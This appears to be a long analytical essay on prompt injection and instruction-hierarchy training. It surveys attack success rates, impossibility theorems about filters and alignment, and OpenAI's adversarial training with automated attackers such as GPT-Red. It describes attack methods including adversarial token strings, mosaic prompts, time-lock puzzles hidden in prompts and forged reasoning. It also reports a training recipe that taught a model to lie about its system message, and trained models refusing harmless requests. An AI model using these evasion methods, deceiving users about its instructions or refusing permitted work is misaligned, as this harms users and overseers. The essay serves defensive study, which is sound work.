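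The Gemini results suggest another difference from image recognition. One attack, beam search, builds strings of odd tokens and is the nearest equivalent to altering pixels. Another, TAP, produces ordinary prose. Shi and colleagues measured how often the best attack text extracted private data through an email tool in test conversations. Between Gemini 2.0 and the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5, that rate fell from 74.8% to 4.2% for beam search but only from 99.8% to 53.6% for TAP. The two models differ in other ways too, and Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater ability made the prose attacks harder to stop. Still, training did best against the attacks most like altered pictures. The attacks that still worked look more like lies told to a person, so the argument from context seems to me the more serious obstacle.

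### One success is enough

Willison dismissed 99% protection in 2022 because an attacker can try again after a failure, so a defender has to stop every attempt. He also rejects the common reply that no security measure is perfect, since parameterised queries give complete protection against SQL injection (Willison, 2025). Programmers sometimes forget to use them, but then they know exactly how to fix the mistake.

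Figures for an older model show how repetition helps an attacker. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that some situations are much easier to attack than others, and that a small chance per attempt does not always grow into near-certainty.

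In a public challenge in 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. Willison (2026) took this as a sign that the laboratories' training makes attacks much harder, but he still advised against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent, the result would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence for attackers like those who took part, but it sets no limit for more skilled attackers.

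Attackers also can't make unlimited attempts without consequences. Google suspended the assistant's account during the challenge because it was receiving so many emails, and David C points out that failed tool calls can reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. Defenders can also search for weaknesses first. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists the company's advantages, including full access to its own models, large amounts of computing power, and reasoning traces that outsiders cannot see. However, an attacker can practise on a private account and then use the finished attack on many people. Shi and colleagues worry most about such universal attacks because they take few resources to build and can target many users at once.

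### The case that training can go far enough

OpenAI's case for optimism rests on GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, expect a "flywheel", in which the attacker and the defenders each improve by training against stronger versions of the other. If they are right, robustness should grow with the computing power used to train both. They used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as was used for the comparable training stage of a recent production model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained against these attacks, failed one-sixth as often on the hardest direct injection test as the company's best model from four months earlier.

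An outside test gives less support to the flywheel. Schneier quotes results from Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The newer model therefore barely improved on this benchmark, despite large gains against OpenAI's own attacker. One possible reason is that the defenders learn only from attacks that GPT-Red can find. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited in its use of attacks hidden in images. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues themselves write that robustness "remains far from solved".

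Anthropic's models have improved more on the same benchmark, with the 15-attempt success rate for attacks falling from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, which led The Decoder to title its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), claimed only that the model is "very hard to prompt inject successfully". In August 2025, Schneier wrote in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* that no AI agent was secure against these attacks. Eleven months later, he still considered general prevention impossible but wrote that developers were getting much better at blocking specific cases.

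Optimists also point out that people fall for tricks and still hold responsible jobs. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it limits the size of refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person, but adds that using such a model may not always be feasible or affordable.

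The Decoder calls the comparison misleading, because users can learn to recognise scams but only OpenAI can repair its model. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't settle how much deception a business could tolerate. Schneier on Security makes the more practical objection that people draw on instinct, social norms and workplace procedures, and tend to stop when something feels wrong. An unsure worker might ask the boss, whereas a model would just decide. The essay also acknowledges that nobody knows how much of this weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from how companies train them.

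Copies of one model share the same weights, so a message that fools one copy is likely to fool many others, whereas human clerks differ in their habits and suspicions. Even if a model and a clerk were equally easy to deceive on average, one good attack could do far more damage against the model.

### What each party means by "fixed"

The laboratories' own statements are closer to the critics' than the argument over training might suggest. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees challenging. A month earlier, Anthropic had called it "far from a solved problem" and said that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that adversarial training is necessary but would not make Gemini immune. The parties differ mainly in which standard they apply:

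| Party | View of a guarantee | Standard it applies or works towards |
|---|---|---|
| Willison | Requires enforced separation, which may be impossible on current architectures | Guarantee; containment in the meantime |
| David C of the National Cyber Security Centre | May never exist | Containment, with deterrence as a help |
| Fogel of OWASP | Unavailable until models and the software around them can enforce privileges | Containment |
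| Schneier | Impossible in the general case | Guarantee, while crediting progress on deterrence |
| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian | Impossible without blocking legitimate requests | Guarantee; they propose training that takes account of context |
| OpenAI | Unlikely | Deterrence, backed by containment |
| Anthropic | No browser agent is immune today | Deterrence |
| Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind | Not achievable by training alone | Deterrence, backed by containment |

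Willison and OpenAI could therefore agree on every measured attack rate and still disagree about whether to give an agent access to a company's bank account. David C writes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Containment has its own weaknesses, and Fogel described attacks that became easier because the commands they needed were already on an approved list.

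## Is there a proof that it cannot be fixed?

Several researchers have tried to replace these informal doubts with theorems. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) make the most direct attempt in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, concluding that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible for models built like today's. Other theorems concern filters around the model, or bad behaviour that training has made rare. Each rules out a particular kind of guarantee under particular assumptions. None proves that a trained model must eventually break the instruction hierarchy, but several show why good test results don't guarantee that it never will.

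### A decision that must not depend on spelling

Pant and colleagues start from a security property that they call Semantic-Faithful Control. Some of a model's outputs carry authority, such as refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to memory. The property requires these decisions to depend only on what the untrusted text means. Let s be the trusted part of the input, let u and u′ be two versions of the untrusted part with the same meaning, and let C(s, u) be the probabilities that the model gives to each such decision. Then

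C(s, u) = C(s, u′) for every s and every such pair.

In the clerk's case, the invoice email might arrive in plain English, in Base64 (a standard way of writing any file as letters and digits), or with meaningless characters at the end. The assistant may comply or refuse depending on what the email says, but it must make the same decision for every version.

Having this property is not quite the same as keeping to an instruction hierarchy. An assistant could have it and still be unsafe, for example if it forwarded the files whenever an email asked, in any encoding. It could also lack the property without harming anyone, for example if it handled an honest request in English but asked for clarification when the same request came in Base64. The property also requires exact equality, so a change in the probability of a tool call from one in a million to two in a million counts as a violation.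 A proof that no model can have this property perfectly would therefore show less about injections than the word "impossible" suggests.

### How the proof runs

The proof begins with the difficulty of telling where text came from. Let Z be one of the model's internal vectors, and suppose that trusted and untrusted text are equally common. Anyone who has to guess the source from Z alone will be wrong at least this often:

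lowest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of vectors from trusted and untrusted text. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0, the best guess about which kind of text a vector came from is no better than a coin toss. At 0.98, the error of that guess is ½ × 0.02, or 1%, and it reaches zero only at a distance of exactly 1.

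The formula is a standard result in statistics. For vectors taken directly from the model's lookup table, the distance is certainly below 1, because a word such as "forward" has the same vector in a system prompt as in an email. Pant and colleagues also found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts, depending on the model, occurred in ordinary user messages.

The email then needs a route to the decision, and attention provides one. Its weighted sum over earlier positions splits into two parts:

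Σ aₜₛ W hₛ = (sum over trusted positions) + (sum over untrusted positions).

The second part is present whenever the model gives the email any weight, which it must do to summarise the email. The paper calls this an exposed control path.

The remaining part of the argument is a lemma about training. The same content can be encoded in an unlimited number of ways, including paraphrases, translations, odd spellings and added nonsense, and training can cover only finitely many of them. Nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat a new encoding like the ones it has seen, so good behaviour on the training set cannot guarantee good behaviour on other encodings.

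From these points Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared representations can guarantee the property. They exempt designs that enforce a separation: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention whose structure keeps untrusted text out of control decisions, outside programs that authorise tool calls, and ASIDE's separate starting vectors. They state that their theorem does not imply that all defences are equally ineffective.

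### Where the proof falls short

The overlap is the weakest point of the argument. It is obvious for the vectors in the lookup table, but the model computes its output from later vectors, which already include information from the context. For those, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than derive it from the architecture. They reason that a model with fully separated vectors could not process user input in the same space as instructions.

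That reason does not hold up. Suppose one of the thousands of numbers in each vector is +1 for trusted text and −1 for untrusted text, and the model uses all the others as before. The two sets of vectors then never coincide, so the distance is 1 and the error is zero, yet the model can still read the email. Edelman and colleagues describe a small network that finds the true role from the last real marker, and such a network could set this number. Pant and colleagues object that an attacker can forge the markers because they belong to the shared vocabulary, but a properly built harness prevents this by splitting typed imitations into ordinary tokens. It would take experiments to find out whether real models record the source of text this cleanly.

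The experiment in the paper does not settle the question. Pant and colleagues ran 300 system prompts and 300 user messages through Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the vectors over each text. They measured the distance between the two groups using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. The distance rose from 0.61 at the start to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last layer measured. They take this as evidence that the two groups overlap substantially throughout.

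That reading has two problems. The two groups contain different texts, so the measurement mixes the effect of role with the effects of subject and style. Ye and colleagues avoided this in their role probes by placing the same passage under each tag in turn. The statistic also cannot show that the groups overlap. If trusted texts gave values between 0 and 1 and untrusted texts gave values between 1.1 and 2.1, a threshold of 1.05 would separate them without error, but the discrepancy would still be well below its maximum. Ye and colleagues' work is better evidence that models confuse roles, but it cannot show that every possible model must do so.

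The step from the training lemma to the conclusion also has a gap. The lemma shows that finite training does not guarantee the right decision on a new encoding, but the proof then treats the property as failing on that encoding, which does not follow. A pocket calculator may add every pair of numbers correctly even though nobody has tested them all, and an engineer can prove that it does by examining the circuit.

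A small example shows that a model can meet the theorem's premises and still keep to the hierarchy. Suppose the developer's message can contain a reserved token meaning "sending allowed", which no outsider can produce, and the model sends a file only if this token is present. The words of the email receive some attention weight, so the control path is exposed in the theorem's sense, but no wording of the email can create the permission. This rule is crude, and training may never find it, but it is possible even with a shared lookup table.

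Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, state the sound part of the lemma more carefully. One example is enough to show that a program has an exploit, but the claim that it has none covers every possible input, so it can be settled by a proof but not by any number of passed tests. They also show that using a better attacker in testing does not change this. If no algorithm can decide which programs in a class are unsafe, any automatic search that uses a learned model to suggest attacks and gives up after a limited number of tries will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs in that class. This applies to automated attackers like OpenAI's GPT-Red, whose failure to find an attack is useful evidence but not proof. Kang and Kim add that even a proof of safety would move the remaining risk elsewhere rather than remove it.

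The behavioural evidence in the June paper is weaker still. Pant and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B a system prompt for a financial service, with strict rules on what to refuse, and tried five known injection techniques. Both models refused all five. The replies changed in length, framing and wording, which the researchers treat as a sign that untrusted text reaches the control path. They acknowledge that these changes do not violate their property, because the refusals stayed the same. They also write that the two models have identical internal geometry, but report measurements of internal vectors only for Llama.

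Better evidence comes from a 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues, which appended strings of odd tokens to harmful requests and got several models to comply with requests they had refused. Pant and colleagues rightly count this as a real violation of their property. It shows that those models lacked the property as companies had trained them, but it doesn't prove that training can't produce it.

### Code and data in shared memory

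Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, an older flaw in ordinary computers. A computer with the von Neumann design keeps its programs and its data in the same memory. For example, a program might reserve room for a supplier's name of 50 characters, and a visitor might enter 500. If the program doesn't check the length, the excess spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses it carefully can get the machine to run it as instructions.

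The repair took about three decades. Programmers added length checks and safer library functions. From 1998, the StackGuard tool placed a known value next to sensitive memory so that a program could detect overwriting. In 2003 the chip maker AMD introduced a hardware bit that marks regions of memory as data the processor must not run. Attackers got around the bit by stringing together pieces of code already in the program, much as the attacks Fogel described use commands already on an approved list. Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust finally removed most of the problem at its source.

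Pant and colleagues offer the comparison as an explanation, not as part of the proof. It supports their practical advice to expect some attacks to succeed, use several layers of defence and limit the damage, but not the claim that sharing a space makes a guarantee impossible. A Java program runs on the same kind of machine, with code and data in the same memory, yet it is safe from ordinary overflows because the language checks every access. As with SQL, safety depends on whether something enforces the boundary.

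### A filter that rewrites prompts

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a narrower defence, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They prove that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every output safe.

The theorems were checked in the proof assistant Lean, so the logic is sound, and any dispute must be about whether the assumptions fit real defences.

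The argument is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let each prompt be a number x from 0 to 1, let its risk equal x, and call it safe if its risk is below 0.5. The wrapper D must leave safe prompts alone, so D(0.49) = 0.49, D(0.499) = 0.499 and D(0.4999) = 0.4999. As safe prompts approach 0.5, so do their outputs. If D is continuous, it cannot jump at 0.5, so D(0.5) = 0.5. D therefore leaves the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, although its risk is not below the threshold.

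In this example the damage can be very small. Consider a wrapper that reflects risky prompts back across the threshold:

D(x) = x for x ≤ 0.5, and D(x) = 1 − x for x > 0.5.

It sends 0.6 to 0.4 and 1 to 0. It is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged, and makes every prompt safe except the one at exactly 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that if behaviour at the threshold is harmless, such as a polite refusal, the theorem is true but does not imply any harm.

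A plain refusal rule avoids the theorem. Let D(x) = x below 0.5 and D(x) = 0 from 0.5 upwards, where 0 stands for a harmless replacement. This wrapper leaves safe prompts alone and makes every output safe. It is discontinuous, since 0.4999 is unchanged and 0.5 becomes 0, but an ordinary filter that passes or blocks a message makes the same kind of jump. The hard part is measuring the risk correctly, and the theorem takes the risk score as given.

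Bhatt and colleagues also prove a stronger result, in which a whole region of prompts stays clearly unsafe. It requires

G > ℓ(K + 1).

Here G is how steeply risk rises at the threshold, K limits how far the wrapper can spread nearby prompts apart, and ℓ is the most that risk changes per unit of distance when the wrapper moves a prompt. In the one-dimensional example the slope is 1 everywhere, so G and ℓ are both 1, and the condition 1 > K + 1 can never hold. The stronger result needs a risk surface that is steep in the direction of danger and nearly flat in the direction the wrapper moves prompts. A wrapper like that barely reduces risk, so danger is likely to remain.

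Their own test shows this. They mapped the risk of prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid, by how indirectly the prompts asked for harmful content and how much they appealed to authority. They then applied a smooth wrapper on the map that moved prompts almost sideways, at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which risk falls fastest. G was 23.6 and ℓ(K + 1) was 1.77, so the condition held easily. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. On the same map, wrappers that could make prompts jump up to eight steps towards safety left no cell unsafe. The theorems did not apply to GPT-5-mini, because its highest risk score only equalled the threshold of 0.5.

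Real prompts are also strings of separate symbols, not points on a line, and it isn't clear what "continuous" should mean for them. Bhatt and colleagues therefore give a version for finite sets. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts alone and makes every prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. If it turns a risky prompt u into a safe prompt v, it also leaves v unchanged, so both end up as v. A filter does this when it replaces an attack with something harmless. Any monitoring for attacks should therefore happen before the rewriting, because the rewriting removes the evidence.

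The theorem covers only these wrappers. The paper explicitly excludes training, architectural changes, hard blocklists, output filters and human review, so the theorem has no direct bearing on whether a company can train a model to keep to the hierarchy.

### Behaviour that the right prompt can bring out

An argument from 2023 does concern training. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

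P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The number α is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed a prompt. Training can make α tiny. But a prompt shifts the balance, because text that is more typical of the bad source makes the model more likely to continue in the same way. If each sentence of such text favours the bad source by a factor of e^β on average, some prompt of the following length, in sentences, will bring the model's behaviour to within ε of the bad source's:

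length = (1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

Suppose ln(1/α) is 18 and β is 5, which are both within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. The bad source then starts with a weight of about one in 66 million, and each sentence of the attack multiplies its odds by about 148. After four sentences, the bad source is about seven times as likely as the good one. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives 4.8, or about five sentences. If training made the bad source another 66 million times rarer, the attack would need only nine sentences.

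Common precautions lengthen the attack without preventing it. A protective system prompt raises the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. Choosing the best of n replies adds only ln n to the sum in brackets. Training on human feedback may even make the attack easier. In one comparison, β was about five times as large in a model with this training as in the version without it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that the training made bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

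They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from 2023. Since nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, they trained a copy to misbehave and used the text that copy wrote as the prompt. The chat model's replies turned bad within a few sentences, roughly as the formula predicted.

The main assumption is that a distinct bad source exists, stays bad whatever the prompt contains, and remains distinguishable from the good one however long the text grows. The theorem also applies only to a model whose weights stay fixed in use, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might not cover methods that intervene while the model runs.

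The mixture does not include the roles that an instruction hierarchy relies on, so a sentence in an email shifts the balance between the two sources like any other sentence. If training taught both sources to assign the same probability to any text under a tool tag, the email could not favour one over the other. β would then be zero for such text, and the formula would not guarantee that an attack could succeed. The evidence that models infer roles from style suggests that they are some way from this, but the theorem does not prove that it is impossible.

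### Hidden meanings and harmless parts

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that judge the meaning of a model's inputs or outputs. Its first argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter that had to recognise every malicious program a model might write would need to be such an algorithm.

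They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also leaves room for a cautious filter that blocks everything it cannot verify, though such a filter would block much that is harmless. Even where such a result applies, it may matter little. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a later analysis of undecidability, points out that proving a filter makes infinitely many errors does not establish a minimum average error rate, or the likelihood or cost of a successful attack. Similarly, infinitely many whole numbers are powers of ten, but only seven of the first million are.

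The second argument holds for texts of limited length. A user can ask the model to scramble its answer with a code that the user can reverse. If the filter doesn't know which codes the user has, any harmless-looking answer might be an encoded forbidden one. A filter that judged answers by their meaning would therefore have to allow every answer or none.

The third and most practical argument comes from Glukhov and colleagues, who describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user splits a forbidden request into harmless parts, asks for each in a separate conversation and assembles the answers. In the extreme case, a filter that allows only two answers can leak anything, one bit at a time. If the clerk's assistant refused to state a salary but would answer yes or no to questions about it, 20 answers could identify one figure among more than a million.

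Such attacks are limited because the attacker must already know how the parts fit together, and sometimes that is what the filter protects. But Glukhov and colleagues note that when the model is an agent, a tool might assemble the parts. An agent might look up a file, copy a paragraph into a draft and send the draft, and each step may be permitted even when the combination is not. If the developer's rules cover only single steps, a model could follow the hierarchy perfectly at every step and still carry out the forbidden combination. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend limiting which users and inputs can reach which tools and data, as ordinary computer security does.

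Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a related conclusion through cryptography. They use time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time. An attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. This works because a prompt can be worded in many innocent ways, and the choice among them can encode a message. A large model can run long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster cannot detect that the puzzle is there.

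The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that ordinary models behave this way, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct is contrived. They reply that security flaws that once looked contrived have later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. Their result is a reason not to rely on a filter that uses little computation to guard a powerful, untrusted model, but it is not an argument against training. A model that solved the puzzle, recognised that the instruction came from a stranger's email and ignored it would be safe, and Ball and colleagues argue that good judgement has to be inside the model.

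### One email, two possible worlds

The argument by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian that an attacker can always make a forbidden request look legitimate is informal, but its core is easy to make exact. Take their example of an email which requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. In one world the approval is real. In the other the sender invented it, and every word of the input is the same. The assistant can't behave differently in the two worlds, so it pays with the same probability p in both:

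chance of paying a fraud + chance of refusing an approved refund = p + (1 − p) = 1.

Neither training nor architecture can change this sum, so this argument is more robust than the others. Only evidence from outside the text, such as a list of approvals that the sender cannot edit, can change it.

The argument still doesn't show that a model must break the hierarchy. An assistant that never gave tool outputs any authority, which is the OpenAI Model Spec's default, would have p = 0. It would never make a payment on the basis of an email, whether the payment was fraudulent or an approved refund. It would keep to the hierarchy but be less useful.

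### What each result leaves open

Researchers have not yet settled whether training can make a model keep to the ranking on every input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data, "if attainable", as an open research problem, and notes that existing definitions of this separation typically cannot be provably enforced.

| Result | What it assumes | What it proves | What it leaves open |
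|---|---|---|---|
| Pant and colleagues | Trusted and untrusted text overlap inside the model; training is finite; nothing enforces a separation | Good decisions on finitely many encodings do not certify good decisions on all of them | Whether a model can learn the right rule anyway; designs that enforce a separation |
| Kang and Kim | No algorithm can decide which programs in the class are unsafe | Passed tests never establish that no exploit exists, however good the attacker in the tests | Proofs of safety for particular systems |
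| Bhatt and colleagues | A continuous wrapper rewrites prompts and leaves safe ones unchanged | Some prompt at the risk threshold keeps its risk | Refusals, training, new architectures, output filters, human review |
| Wolf and colleagues | Fixed weights; a distinct bad source of text within the model | Some prompt brings out the bad behaviour, and its length grows only slowly as the behaviour gets rarer | Whether text under a tool tag can shift the balance; methods that act while the model runs |
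| Glukhov and colleagues | A filter judges one text at a time; the user can decode or assemble the answers | The filter cannot catch every forbidden meaning and still allow useful answers | Limits on access to tools and data; rules about combinations of steps |
| Ball and colleagues | Time-lock puzzles exist; the filter is much faster than the model | For some specially built models, no such filter can spot harmful prompts | Ordinary models; safeguards inside the model |
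| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian | True and false claims look identical, and the text is the only evidence | No policy can accept every genuine request and reject every forged one | Evidence from outside the text; models that act on no such claims |

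## What does training on the hierarchy achieve?

The theorems don't settle how well a trained model can keep to the hierarchy, so we have to look at experiments. OpenAI has run the largest ones. Its models have become much harder to turn against the people they work for, even with some kinds of attack that weren't used in training. But persistent attackers still succeed some of the time.

### The first recipe

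Training a model on conflicts requires a correct answer for each one. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues found ways to produce these answers automatically. For compatible instructions, they took a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split the parts across different ranks. The system message might ask for the poem and the user for Spanish. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had come from the system message.

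When instructions conflicted, the correct answer in training was usually the one the model would have written without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. After this training, the clerk's assistant should write the same invoice summary whether or not the email contains a hidden request. If the model could not carry on without the lower-ranked instruction, for example because the user had written only an attempt to give it a new identity, it learned to refuse.

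For tasks that only involve processing a text, such as summarising it, Wallace and colleagues added a temporary system message telling the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They used GPT-4 to identify answers in which the model followed those instructions anyway, and discarded them. They then trained the model on the remaining answers without the temporary message, so that it learned to behave as if the message were always there. For web browsing, they trained a separate model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it when it confused the target model.

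One part of the recipe looks unwise. It tries to protect the system message by training the model to act as if it could not see that message. In one example, a user asks what the first message of the chat says, and the answer treated as correct is the false claim that the user's own question is the first message.

Training made the model 63% better at resisting attempts to extract its system message. Its resistance to jailbreaks also rose by more than 30%, although the researchers had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. The trained model sometimes refused or ignored harmless requests, but the researchers were confident that more data would fix this.

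Later OpenAI models trained on the hierarchy still failed against kinds of attack that their training had not covered. Although GPT-5.1 had substantial robustness training, forged reasoning, the attack Ye and colleagues studied, succeeded against it in about 95% of attempts, according to Wallace and colleagues' paper on GPT-Red. OpenAI's researchers had discovered the attack independently.

Academic groups meanwhile pursued a simpler goal than the full ranking, training models to respect one boundary, between instructions and data. *StruQ* (2025), by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, marks the boundary with reserved tokens and fine-tunes the model to take instructions from one side only. *SecAlign* (2025), from an overlapping group, gives the model two answers to each attacked prompt, one that follows the real instruction and one that follows the injected instruction, and trains it to prefer the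 first. Training on the wrong answer too seems to help. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) reports that SecAlign's training made the gap between the log-probabilities of good and bad answers 2.8 times as large as training on good answers alone did. Separating instructions from data suits the invoice email, which is only data, but it cannot settle a conflict between the developer and the clerk, because both give instructions.

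### Simple tasks, graded by code

OpenAI's next published recipe, IH-Challenge, came out in March 2026 and uses reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt several times, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three ways in which this can go wrong:

- The model may break the higher-ranked rule because the task is too hard, and then a low score teaches it nothing about rank.
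- If another language model does the grading, it may reward wrong answers.
- The model may discover that refusing everything earns a good score.

Guo and colleagues therefore kept the tasks very simple. Each task has a rule in a higher-ranked message, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that checks the answer. The rule might be to answer only "Yes" or "No", to include the word "kiwi", or never to reveal a specific PIN. Harder tasks combine up to six such rules, or ask the model to find the last city named in a text and print it in a fixed format. Because the rule is always in the higher-ranked message, the researchers can write the checking program before anyone knows what the attack will be.

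A language model wrote the tasks and the checking programs, along with sample answers that should pass and others that should fail. Guo and colleagues dropped every task whose program misclassified its sample answers and reviewed the rest by hand.

During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails fills the empty slot. It proposes a message. A tool inserts the message into the task, runs the current version of the model being trained (the defender) and reports whether the answer passed. The attacker then revises its message and tries again until it stops or runs out of attempts, and the defender trains on the final message. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder over time because it searches for weaknesses in the latest defender.

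The attacker model serves as the opponent in the adversarial training formula, but it finds a bad change to the input, not necessarily the worst one. A defender that passes every task has learned to resist the attacks this attacker can find in a limited number of tries.

Grading with code is also less reliable than it seems. Wallace and colleagues show that OpenAI's later attackers learned to exploit ambiguous cases. In one example, the system message forbade Unicode symbols, among other things, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grader would count as a violation. Some of the failures that remain after training probably come from similar ambiguity about what a rule meant.

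The researchers created GPT-5-Mini-R by applying the method to GPT-5-Mini, a small version of GPT-5. Across 16 tests, the average share of answers that kept to the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, so failures fell by almost two-thirds. In conversations that people had written to provoke older OpenAI models, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 when system and user instructions conflicted, and from 0.83 to 0.95 when developer and user instructions did. When system and developer instructions conflicted, it stayed at 0.86, for reasons that aren't clear. The lack of improvement there matters because a provider can use the system rank for safety rules that companies building on its model must not switch off.

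The training also helped with problems that look quite different from the PIN and kiwi examples. On an internal test of injections in tool outputs, with goals such as making an agent send malicious emails, the score rose from 0.44 to 1.00. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose only from 0.88 to 0.91, though there was less room to improve. When the system message contained a safety policy, the share of unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The training slightly reduced the quality of ordinary chat.

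A model with a perfect score on the internal test may still be vulnerable. The test uses the same attacks however the model responds, while a real attacker who fails will try something else.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 remote workers in the United States to attack the models and revise their attempts. The workers were not chosen for security expertise, and their education ranged from high school to a PhD. Each worker took on ten combinations of a model and a type of task. For each combination, the researchers put $30 per assigned worker into a prize pot, usually $510 in total, which the successful attackers shared. Each winner therefore earned more on a hard task, and nobody gained by sharing a trick with other workers.

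| Target | Tasks attacked | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which an attack succeeded | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with an output monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The output monitor was a second run of the same model, which read the conversation and the answer to look for violations. If it found one, the attack counted as a failure.

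These results are much better evidence of progress than the static tests. The workers made more attempts against the trained model but succeeded at only a third as many tasks. Training therefore helps to deter attacks, since each success took several times as much effort. But it is far from a guarantee, because ordinary people with a few hundred dollars at stake still succeeded at one task in nine. The tasks were small and exact, so the model did not have to guess what anyone meant.

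The researchers then replaced the workers with a GPT-5 model whose safety guardrails they had removed. They trained it to attack by rewarding it each time the grading program found that GPT-5-Mini-R had broken a rule. This time GPT-5-Mini-R's weights stayed fixed. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate climbed gradually throughout its training. The output monitor slowed the climb considerably but didn't stop it.

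Given this experiment, the figure of 94.1% should be read as the model's resistance to attackers of a certain strength. The same model will do worse against a stronger one. Few real attackers could copy the experiment exactly, since it needs a powerful starting model and a grader that reports every success. But a developer who leaves a released model unchanged for a year is in the same position as the experiment's fixed defender. Guo and colleagues end by asking what would happen if attacker and defender trained at the same time.

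### Training the attacker as well

OpenAI gave its answer in July 2026 with GPT-Red, the attacker that it used to harden GPT-5.6. The method is self-play, in which two sides improve by competing with each other. Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it alongside a varied group of defenders. One round runs as follows:

1. The system picks a task from a large collection, such as answering a question from a mailbox, and a defender to carry it out.
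2. It chooses where the attack may go, for instance the body of one email, and sets a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies what happened and revises it. When it is satisfied or out of time, it submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules of the exercise, and GPT-Red then earns nothing.
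5. The defender meets the final attack in the middle of its work and carries on. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one if it resists and also completes the original task.
6. Training updates both sides.

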